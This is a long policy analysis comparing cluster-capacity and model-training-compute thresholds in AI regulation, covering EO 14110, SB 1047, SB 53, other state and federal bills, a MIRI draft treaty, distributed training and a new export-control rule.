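Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 both combined a cluster threshold of 10^20 OP/s with a model threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom's objections to SB 1047 concerned the model threshold, so they don't settle whether the cluster threshold was worth having. That depends on whether it would give officials information about machines and training that a model threshold would not.

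### How long a cluster takes to reach 10^26 operations

Training compute is capacity × utilisation × time, so a cluster exactly at the threshold needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. A cluster half that size can train the same model in about 58 days, and its owner never has to report the cluster. Utilisation may also be lower. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 30% for a very large training run, which would make both runs a third longer. The table counts H100s at dense 16-bit precision.

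| Capacity in OP/s | Number of H100s | Days to 10^26 at 40% utilisation | Days at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^21 (Colossus 2 in November 2026) | 1,475,000 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 10^20 (the threshold) | 101,000 | 29 | 39 |
| 5 × 10^19 | 50,500 | 58 | 77 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 20,200 | 145 | 193 |
| 10^19 | 10,100 | 289 | 386 |

A developer could train on an even smaller cluster for years, but this would make little commercial sense. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become about three times as efficient and chips deliver about 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. A developer that starts later can therefore overtake one that is partway through a very long run. By this reasoning, the longest worthwhile run lasts about 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

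At 40% utilisation, the smallest cluster that can reach 10^26 operations in 8.6 months has a capacity of about 1.1 × 10^19 OP/s, or 11,000 H100s. So the gap covers clusters from about a ninth of the threshold up to the threshold. Oracle's site at Batam in Indonesia, for example, falls in this range. According to Epoch AI, it had about 84,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 35 days.

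Few developers would choose a smaller cluster just to avoid the order's reporting duty, because doubling the length of a training run is a far greater burden than sending the government an address and a capacity figure. They would be more tempted if the threshold triggered something more burdensome, such as a licence requirement.

### Six cases

The table applies the order's cluster definition and a model threshold of 10^26 operations to six invented cases, using H100s at dense 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

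| Case | Does the cluster trigger apply? | Does the model trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloud tenant:** a developer rents 50,000 of the 120,000 H100s in one data centre for 60 days | Yes, to the owner | Yes, to the developer |
| **Idle cluster:** 120,000 H100s with nothing running on them | Yes | No |
| **Long run on a small cluster:** 20,000 H100s for 150 days | No | Yes |
| **Run across two sites:** 60,000 H100s at each site for 30 days | Not under the order, but possibly under SB 1047 and BIS's proposal if the link is fast enough | Yes |
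| **Cluster that only serves users:** 150,000 H100s running finished models | Unclear under the order, but yes under SB 1047's definition | No |
| **Climate supercomputer:** 110,000 H100s used only for climate science | Unclear under the order, but yes under SB 1047's definition | No |

The cloud tenant and the developer with the small cluster both use about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, so they could train the same model. The model trigger gives the same result for both, but the cluster trigger applies only to the cloud tenant's machines, because they are in a larger data centre.

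### Notice before training starts

A large cluster takes months or years to build, so officials can learn about it before anyone trains a model on it. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin went from no operating capacity in late January 2026 to about 450,000 H100 equivalents by mid-April. BIS's proposed rule covered plans for the next six months, so it would have required Microsoft to give notice in 2025.

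The order's model trigger also gave some notice, because developers had to report planned training. But training plans can change much faster than building plans. Suppose a developer using all of Colossus 2 planned to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations, but continued because the model was still improving. At 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations less than ten hours later. The government might not receive a report on the model until after the run had finished, though it would have received one on the cluster long before.

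However, a cluster report gives this warning only once. After reporting a cluster, its owner could train any number of models on it without the cluster trigger requiring another report.

### Developers who report nothing

A model trigger relies on developers to report their own work. Heim and colleagues warn that this may be unreliable, because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. They also criticise the executive order and the EU's proposed AI Act for not developing practical ways to detect violations, such as random inspections.

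When a developer rents computing capacity from another company, a cluster trigger requires that company to report the cluster. Epoch AI lists QTS as the builder of Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, Microsoft as the owner of the chips, and OpenAI as a likely user. If OpenAI trained a reportable model there without reporting it, Microsoft would still have had to report the cluster.

That report would not have mentioned OpenAI, since the order did not ask owners to name users. Officials would have had to ask Microsoft separately, and ask again periodically, because users change. Epoch AI notes, for example, that SpaceX has begun renting some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google.

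If a developer owns its clusters, as Meta does, there is no second company to report it. A company willing to hide a model might also try to hide the cluster, although a building that uses hundreds of megawatts is much harder to hide. Egan and Heim suggested that companies with large in-house clusters might also keep records of how those clusters are used, but left the details to further research.

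Unreleased models pose a similar problem, because outsiders have no product to test. The order's model trigger legally covered these models, since it depended on training rather than release. A cluster report could help officials notice that a company had enough machines to train a large model but had announced none, though it could not show that such a model existed.

### Computing outside final training runs

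A model trigger counts the operations used to train one model, but developers spend most of their research computing budgets on other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' research computing spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
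|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to work such as experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the companies never released. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, chip speed, a range of utilisation rates, and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

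The estimates are rough. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 makes up about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final runs, but it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

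A cluster trigger covers machines whatever they are used for. A rule that counts only final training runs leaves out the computing power used to serve customers and most of the research that makes those runs possible.

A cluster trigger also covers machines that train many models below the model threshold. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could perform 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. At roughly 2 × 10^25 operations per run, the site would perform more than 4 × 10^26 operations a month without any single model reaching 10^26. Under the order's default thresholds, Microsoft would have had to report the site, but the developer would not have had to report any of the models.

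A cluster report would show only the site's total capacity, though, not how its users divided it between experiments, final runs and customers. It would also miss smaller developers. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's spending would pay for about 8,000 chips running all year and Z.ai's for about 12,000, both far below the threshold. MiniMax rents all its research computing, so any duty to report a cluster it used would fall on the cloud provider.

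### Location and security

The order required owners to report where their clusters were, but outsiders can already find many of the largest ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that sites with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The order's threshold was at the top of this range, so the addresses it required were the ones officials could most easily have found themselves.

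A report from the owner is more useful for details that satellites can't show, such as which chips a site contains. That information is missing for Alibaba's Zhangbei site.

The order asked developers, not cluster owners, about security, but a developer that rents its machines does not handle the data center's physical security. Egan and Heim similarly argued that the cybersecurity measures in the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made in 2023 would be effective only if compute providers carried them out as well as developers.

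### Checking developers' figures

Officials could also compare the number of operations a developer reports with the capacity of the cluster it used. Suppose a developer rents a whole cluster of 10^20 OP/s for 60 days. At full theoretical speed, the cluster can perform at most 5.2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer reports more than that, either the figure is wrong or it used other machines as well.

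A developer trying to avoid a model threshold would underreport its training compute, however, and cluster capacity is a poor check on that. If the developer reported a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, officials could not tell whether it had used the remaining capacity for experiments or for a larger model. A wide gap between capacity and reported training is normal and need not mean that the developer is hiding anything. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research computing as on its final training runs. To detect underreporting, officials would need records of individual jobs, which the order's cluster reports did not include.

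### Training across several sites

Developers can train one model at several sites, with a copy at each, much as they do across groups of chips in one cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that developers will do this more often because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site.

Large companies already split training between sites. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across two data centres 1,000 km apart. In November 2025, Microsoft announced in *Infinite scale* that it had connected its Atlanta site to the one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to the news site GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a manager at the company, described the result as "a network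 of sites supporting that one job".

Epoch AI examined whether this could continue on a much larger scale. Its hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster is spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The sites spend about five seconds on each batch of data and then have a quarter of a second to exchange results, so communication lengthens training by at most 5%. Light covers the distance in about 24 milliseconds, so delay is less of a problem than the volume of data, which requires links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would still cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

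Epoch AI concludes that a cluster spread across several sites is feasible, but expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power. Using several sites requires more permits and more complicated engineering, and adds more links that can fail.

The order counted only machines in a single data centre, but the individual sites in these arrangements are often large enough to pass the threshold alone. Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are both several times above it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design would have about 110,000 chips, each faster than an H100. Google's neighbouring sites at Council Bluffs and Omaha were each below the threshold in January 2026 but had about 160,000 and 140,000 H100 equivalents by June, according to Epoch AI.

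The gap is wider for methods that need only slow links, because all three legal definitions also require fast networking. In ordinary training, the sites exchange results after every batch, but with DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method, each site works through many batches between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors increased the interval to 500 batches with only a small loss in performance, which cut communication 500-fold.

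*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States using links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, below the order's minimum of 100 Gbit/s. In Google's tests of the method, models averaged 64.1% on standard benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports comparable performance for models of various sizes and designs.

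Sites with such slow links would count as separate clusters under the order, SB 1047 and BIS's proposal. But a 12-billion-parameter model is small compared with the most advanced ones, and this experiment does not show that the method works at 10^26 operations. The loss in performance also grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites research on the original DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of training compute.

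Drafters could replace the minimum speed with a test of whether the machines work together. Scher and colleagues do this in their draft treaty, which also counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". This would cover machines joined by slow links, but it would give up one of the main advantages of a cluster trigger, that an owner can tell from the equipment alone whether a duty applies.

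Some groups go further and train models over the internet, using computers owned by many different people. No single owner has a large cluster to report, though there may be an organiser who could report the model. Epoch AI found that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the leading ones. Templar, the largest active network it found, performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take three and a half years. These projects have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the most advanced models, but Epoch AI doubts that they will gather enough machines to catch up this decade.

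### Clusters abroad

A national reporting rule can't easily cover clusters with foreign owners. Epoch AI lists G42, an Emirati company, as the owner of a site in the United Arab Emirates and OpenAI as its user. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected the site to reach about 250,000 H100 equivalents by December and two million by 2028. BIS's proposed rule covered American companies and people in the United States, so G42 would not have had to report the cluster. The rule's model trigger would still have applied to OpenAI, which would have had to report any sufficiently large model it trained there.

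If both the owner and the developer are foreign, an American rule of either kind may miss them, and officials may not know who they are. Epoch AI's table lists no owner or user for a site at Nusajaya in Malaysia that had about 280,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026.

### More efficient training

The same cluster can train a more capable model each year because developers find better algorithms and data. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 needed about a twenty-seventh of the computing power that the same result required when President Biden signed the order three years earlier. The threshold would have had to fall from 10^20 OP/s to about 4 × 10^18 OP/s to cover clusters that could train equally capable models in the same time. That estimate is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for annual progress is twofold to sixfold, or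 8 to 216 times over three years.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

Model thresholds go out of date for the same reason. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI points out, so a newer model can fall below a threshold an older one exceeded.

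Because clusters keep growing, a single threshold can't for long both track dangerous capabilities and limit reports to exceptional machines. Officials have a reason to lower the threshold every year for the first purpose and to raise it for the second.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting an expert panel revise thresholds quickly. The panel would use broad tests of AI capabilities and could adjust a threshold when a model matched the previous best performance with less computing power. The paper acknowledges that such tests are still imprecise and recommends a substantial safety margin.

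### Scientific computing and recommendation systems

A cluster trigger also covers machines unrelated to advanced AI models. Climate scientists often need 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at only about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. The climate supercomputer in the table of cases would exceed the threshold because of a 16-bit speed that its users might never need.

Recommendation systems are a harder case. Social networks and online shops use large numbers of chips to train models that choose which posts, advertisements or products to show people. Because these models are AI systems, even the order's narrower wording, "for training AI", would cover a large enough cluster built for them. A model trigger would cover such a system only if its own training passed the model threshold.

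Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the most advanced AI. That conclusion covers chips everywhere, so the share may differ at sites above the threshold.

How much it matters that a trigger catches clusters used for other work depends on the duty. A climate laboratory could report its address and capacity in an afternoon, and officials could then ignore the report. There is also some reason to include these clusters, since the owner of one used for recommendations could start training a language model on it without buying new chips. Screening customers would be more burdensome, although SB 1047 limited it to those who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

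### Proposals for much lower thresholds

MIRI's draft treaty would set the threshold more than 6,000 times lower than the order did. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead an agreement that prevents anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They concede that governments currently lack the political will for it.

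The treaty would cover any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place, have links totalling more than 25 Gbit/s between machines, or work together. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision and cost around $500,000 in 2025. A single rack of NVIDIA's newer chips and "every supercomputer" would count.

The duties are also much heavier than the order's. Each country would have to:

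- move all such clusters into declared sites that inspectors can visit;
- send an international body a register of the chips, with their locations, serial numbers and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips; and
- report any training run of more than 10^22 operations before it starts, and ban runs of more than 10^24.

Scher and colleagues used the time formula to choose the cluster threshold. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a cluster just small enough to avoid the register could therefore train a model that required approval, but would find it impractical to train a prohibited one. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, since few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and thought smaller clusters would be too hard to find. They admit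 even a threshold of 16 would be hard to enforce, and that it might later have to fall to 8.

As one alternative, they suggest introducing the limit in stages. Countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. The first stage's cutoff almost exactly matches the order's threshold at 16-bit precision. However, staging would give governments more time to hide the smaller sites.

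If the aim is to protect a model threshold of 10^26 operations, the same method gives a cluster threshold well below the order's. A cluster just below 10^20 OP/s can reach that total in about a month. Making the run take two years at 40% utilisation would require a cluster threshold of about 4 × 10^18 OP/s, or 4,000 H100s. Adjusting the original threshold for three years of gains in training efficiency gives roughly the same figure. At the treaty's estimate of about $31,000 per chip, 4,000 H100s cost $125 million, so a threshold 25 times lower than the order's would still apply only to owners with very large budgets.

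## Why later frontier-AI laws left the cluster trigger out

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations for models but dropped the duties for companies that rent out large clusters. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and neither appears to regulate cluster operators. No California legislator seems to have publicly explained the omission.

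### What triggers the later laws

The table compares the three state laws with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026.

| Law | What triggers it | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
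| New York's RAISE Act | Developing frontier models, with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Being a large developer of frontier models | Developers | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Supplying a general-purpose model, with extra duties generally starting at 10^25 operations | Model providers | Document the model; above the threshold, also assess and reduce serious risks |
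| Executive Order 14409 | A model's cyber capabilities, measured by a classified test | Developers that volunteer | Give the government 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners receive it |

None of these descriptions includes a duty for cluster operators. The enacted text of California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no such duty either. For New York, the table relies on a November 2026 report by the trade publication The Paypers, and for Illinois on a July 2026 alert by Morrison Foerster.

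The term "provider" in the EU AI Act can be misleading, because it means a company that supplies a model, not one that rents out computing power. Besides the number of operations, EU officials can also consider factors such as the cost, length and energy use of training. But these describe a training run, and a company that only owns the machines has nothing to report under these rules.

Executive Order 14409 doesn't use computing power as a trigger. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order left officials to define which models it covers, based on the models' cyber capabilities. A presidential memorandum signed three days later comes closer to regulating clusters. It directs officials to help industry secure data centres, which could include sharing information and testing defences together. The service's summary mentions neither customer checks nor a register of data centres.

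These laws can still apply to a cloud company that trains its own models. Google, for example, has duties as a developer. CoreWeave and Oracle, which own some of the sites above 10^20 OP/s, mainly rent out computing power. They would have duties under SB 53 only if they trained a large enough model themselves, no matter how many customers trained one on their machines.

### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

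SB 53 kept several parts of the earlier bill, including published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It also kept CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster and the only cluster the law mentions. If the state provides the money, a group of 14 academics, union representatives and other experts must plan CalCompute and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The plan must recommend how CalCompute would choose its users and projects, which is the law's only provision on who may use a large cluster.

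The bill began with these less disputed parts. In July 2025, its official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", although Wiener had just added the duties for developers. Neither the July version nor the enacted text regulates cluster operators, so legislators may never have voted to remove such a duty from SB 53. Wiener could have left it out when he wrote the new bill.

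An error in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of trigger. The analysis described large developers as those with access to 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", which would require a cluster with about 67,000 times the capacity of Colossus 2. The bill itself used 10^26 as the total number of operations in training.

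### The missing explanation

Legislators and their staff remembered the earlier duty. Bennett noted that SB 1047 would have required operators to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model, and listed the fines. Two months later, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) noted that SB 1047 had covered "those providing the computing power" as well as developers. Neither analysis explained why SB 53 covered only developers.

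Bennett did discuss other differences from SB 1047. Under the new bill, he wrote, developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, not maintain the ability to do so, and the attorney general would update the bill's scope in place of the board planned in SB 1047. Wiener's statement, which both analyses reproduce, describes the new bill's duties for developers and its plans for CalCompute but does not discuss cluster operators. Any explanation for the missing duty is therefore an inference, even where there is good evidence for the bill's general direction.

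### The move to transparency

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their models' risks, governments collect incident reports, and outsiders help assess the models.

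Wiener said that SB 53 drew on the report. Bennett called the bill a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency, and the Senate analysis described it as narrower than SB 1047. The lobbying firm MultiState suggested in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for Wiener to add the duties for developers.

SB 53 probably left out the cluster trigger in large part because it mainly requires developers to publish what they do, whereas SB 1047 was meant to prevent disasters, partly through checks before training began. SB 53 requires a report on a new model only when the developer makes the model available to others, so screening customers before training would have had little connection to that duty.

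Cluster duties were one of several demanding provisions that lawmakers dropped or weakened. Bennett's committee wanted independent audits from 2030, but the enacted text doesn't require them. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with audits and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final law limits those fines to $1 million, according to The Paypers. It also appears to have dropped the audits, since Morrison Foerster describes Illinois as the first state to require annual audits.

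Still, a law that emphasizes transparency could include a cluster trigger, since requiring an owner to report a cluster's address and capacity is itself a transparency measure. SB 1047 had no such duty to carry over, because it required operators to keep records on customers but didn't require them to report their machines. The passages that Bennett and the bill's supporters quoted from the expert report contain no argument for or against duties on cloud companies.

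The report concluded that training-compute thresholds might work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities" that deserve closer attention. A cluster-capacity threshold could serve the same purpose, so the report's criticism of thresholds is also not an argument for leaving out clusters. The legislature ultimately added a revenue test.

### Opposition from industry and privacy groups

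Privacy groups and businesses had objected to customer screening in 2024. Wiener might have dropped it to reduce their opposition, but this is also an inference.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large cloud companies, opposed SB 53 in September 2025 even though it placed no duties on companies for renting out clusters. If Wiener omitted such a duty to win these groups over, he failed, although they might have opposed the bill more strongly with it.

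The pattern fits privacy groups better. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had objected to customer screening, is listed as neither a supporter nor an opponent of SB 53. Oakland Privacy, a local group, supported the bill. But the Foundation had also objected to SB 1047's vague definitions and to criminal penalties for developers whose safety judgements turned out to be wrong. SB 53 has only civil penalties, and that change could have softened the group's position, as could the removal of the screening duty.

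The cluster duty may also have lacked a strong defender. Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, but its main concern with large cloud companies had been their power over prices and access. Customer screening did not address that concern, though CalCompute partly did. In the arguments quoted in the Senate analysis, no supporter asks for the duty to be restored.

### Customer screening as a federal matter

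A state has some reason to leave customer screening to the federal government. Cloud companies serve customers across the country and abroad, and deciding whether a foreign company poses a security risk often requires intelligence that only federal agencies have. When Wiener was preparing SB 53, the Commerce Department had proposed its own cloud screening requirements but had not finalised them.

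In December 2024, Republican Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill kept the 10^20 OP/s threshold and would have created an office in the Commerce Department to receive reports from data centres above it. The office could also have prohibited the release of a model that posed serious biological, nuclear or cyber risks.

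The bill defined a covered data centre as machines in one place with enough capacity, "including those connected" by networking of more than 100 Gbit/s. Executive Order 14110 required fast networking, but the word "including" seems to make it only an example in the bill. A building with 101,000 H100s could therefore count even if its links were too slow to train a large model well.

Under the Senate bill, as in the executive order, cluster size would have triggered only reporting. The screening duty would have applied to companies that rented out computing power or sold advanced chips to foreigners, whatever the size of the deal. They would have had to collect the customer's name, the names of its ultimate owners, and the location where it would use the product. Sellers would also have had to report customers who could threaten national security. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction,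 when that Congress ended.

Under SB 53, state officials can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, and the law does not apply where federal law overrides it. Both provisions concern developers, and neither treats customer screening as a federal responsibility.

Newsom's veto message is evidence against this explanation, because he disagreed with the view that California had no role in addressing AI's effects on national security. Wiener had already been willing to regulate cloud companies while the Commerce Department was considering its own rule. There is no record of either man later changing his mind.

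### The loss of the federal definition

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 two weeks after Wiener introduced SB 53. California then had no current federal definition of a large cluster to cite, and companies might have had to measure their clusters' capacity solely to comply with state law.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 explains little about why later laws left out the cluster trigger, and no legislator is known to have cited it as a reason. SB 1047 contained its own definition of a computing cluster, so it would have worked without the order. SB 53 uses the order's general threshold for models, 10^26 operations, even though the revocation removed that threshold along with the one for clusters, so California could have kept the cluster threshold too.

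### Hardware growth

Legislators might have left the trigger out because clusters keep growing and the number would soon need changing. This too is an inference, and the timing doesn't support it well. Three months after Newsom signed SB 53, only 11 known sites had passed the threshold at 16-bit precision, which is few enough to regulate.

The explanation fits Illinois and New York somewhat better, because more sites had passed the capacity threshold by mid-2026, but a reporting rule would still have affected few firms.

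Legislators could also have kept a cluster threshold and ordered a yearly review in case it became outdated. They did this for models, keeping the 10^26 threshold even though Bennett acknowledged that developers might soon need less computing power to train a dangerous model.

### Identifying developers by revenue

The legislature added a revenue test to SB 53 because, as Bennett wrote, it would avoid "undue burdens on smaller startups". His committee proposed a minimum of $100 million a year, a figure Anthropic had used in its proposal for transparency rules. The final law raised the minimum to $500 million. It also omitted an earlier version's statement that a threshold of 10^26 operations captured only developers with ample resources.

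Legislators may also have seen less need for cloud companies to help find developers. A company with $500 million in revenue is hard to overlook, and officials can ask it directly about its models. But Bennett presented the revenue test as a way to spare small companies, not as a replacement for customer screening.

Revenue is also a poor guide to who can train a large model. Suppose Quillfern, the invented start-up, has $2 billion from investors but only $20 million in annual revenue. It can pay $180 million to rent enough chips to train a model with just over 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, Quillfern is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic report when it releases the model, but the law doesn't require it to have a safety framework or to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using the model internally.

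If Quillfern never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish even the basic report. It would still have to report a serious incident, but the law's fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers. Under SB 1047, the cloud provider would at least have recorded who Quillfern was and what it said it planned to do.

### Was the omission a mistake?

The argument that leaving out the cluster trigger was a mistake begins with Quillfern. SB 53 relies on developers to identify themselves, so the state may never learn of a start-up that ignores the law. The start-up's cloud provider, an outside company, knows how much computing power it used. Requiring cloud providers to notify the state would have given officials a way to find developers that had not come forward.

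SB 53 gives some support to this argument. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to favour definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can check. Companies can readily apply a cluster trigger before training, and outsiders can readily check it, but it is less simple unless the law specifies the numerical precision at which capacity is measured. However, the law doesn't require the department to consider a new category for cluster operators.

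Whistleblowers are the law's main alternative source of inside information. The law protects frontier developers' employees who work on serious safety risks when they report certain dangers or violations. These employees can know far more than a cloud provider, including what a model did in a safety test or whether managers ignored the result. But the protection doesn't cover a cloud company's engineer who notices an unusually large computing job. The engineer could report a serious incident as a member of the public, but the law doesn't count training a large model without telling anyone as an incident.

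The case for leaving out the know-your-customer duty is that SB 1047's version would have achieved little. An operator could have accepted a customer's false answer without telling anyone, and the screening would have been aimed at a handful of customers, most of them companies whose names officials already knew.

There is also a political argument for leaving the trigger out. California's governor had just vetoed a demanding bill, so section 22604 never took effect, and a narrower bill had a better chance of becoming law. Publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents are now legal duties. Including a disputed privacy provision might have put those duties at risk for a small gain.

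On balance, it was sensible to leave out section 22604 as written. The better criticism is that legislators don't appear to have considered a lighter duty in its place. The law could have required cloud providers to notify the state once a customer had used enough computing power to train a frontier model, giving only the customer's name and the number of chip-hours. This would have helped identify companies like Quillfern without requiring providers to judge customers' intentions or keep seven years of access logs. It would still have missed developers that owned their clusters or split their work among providers.

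### Pending federal bills

Several bills in Congress in 2026 concern computing power, but none of the four below is known to restore customer screening above a set cluster capacity. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

Senator Bernie Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act comes closest to a cluster trigger. It would stop companies from building or expanding large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) reports that the bill covers sites above 20 megawatts with densely packed racks or liquid cooling. The bill had no cosponsors a month after Sanders introduced it in March.

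Measuring a site in megawatts avoids the disputes over precision and sparsity, and officials can estimate power demand from outside the building. At Colossus's ratio of chips to power in March 2025, a 20-megawatt site holds about 13,000 chips and has a capacity of roughly 1.3 × 10^19 OP/s at 16-bit precision, about an eighth of the executive order's threshold. But newer chips perform more operations for the same power, so the computing capacity allowed under a megawatt limit will keep rising.

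The moratorium bill also provides for quarterly Energy Department reports on each AI data centre, backed by powers to inspect sites and demand documents. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on the bill-tracking site congress.wiki, the bill's reporting and verification duties are expected to add significantly to operators' costs. The government would learn more about the machines than it did under the 2023 order, but the duties would not identify who rents them.

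Republican U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would require developers of models above a threshold of 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. That threshold would not create immediate duties for cloud companies. However, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the department's plan for future oversight would have to include proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud computing. The department would have 360 days to send Congress its recommendations, according to CongressDocket. Hawley's bill could therefore lead to duties for cluster operators, but probably only through another law.

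The Congressional Research Service also mentions a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would set rules for transparency and for testing frontier models. The agency describes no duties in the draft tied to computing clusters.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a new federal agency to monitor frontier AI "at all stages of the lifecycle" and a pause on advanced AI development until the agency has rules in place. The summary lists no duty to report clusters or screen customers, though an agency with such a broad task might later want both.

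The Sanders superintelligence bill would regulate AI systems based on what they can do. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains that the bill lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The article argues that this would outlaw systems already in use, because the bill's sponsors have said that current models can automate research.

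If a customer stored a prohibited model on a cloud company's machines, prosecutors could argue that the company also possessed it and so violated the ban on possession. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The company could answer that the customer controlled the model and that the company had no way to see what the model could do. The risk of prosecution might push cloud companies to question their customers, but it would not give them a threshold for deciding whom to question.

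Casar now wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, in the next Congress. Much of that work would be experiments, which a model trigger doesn't count, so cluster reports might be more useful to the bill's drafters.

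## How a capacity trigger returned in export controls

On 19 November 2026, computing capacity again became a legal trigger in the United States, this time in a rule about chips abroad. An exporter or data centre now needs a licence if advanced AI chips will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Those companies had been renting chips overseas that US law stopped them from buying.

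### Why renting a chip was not an export

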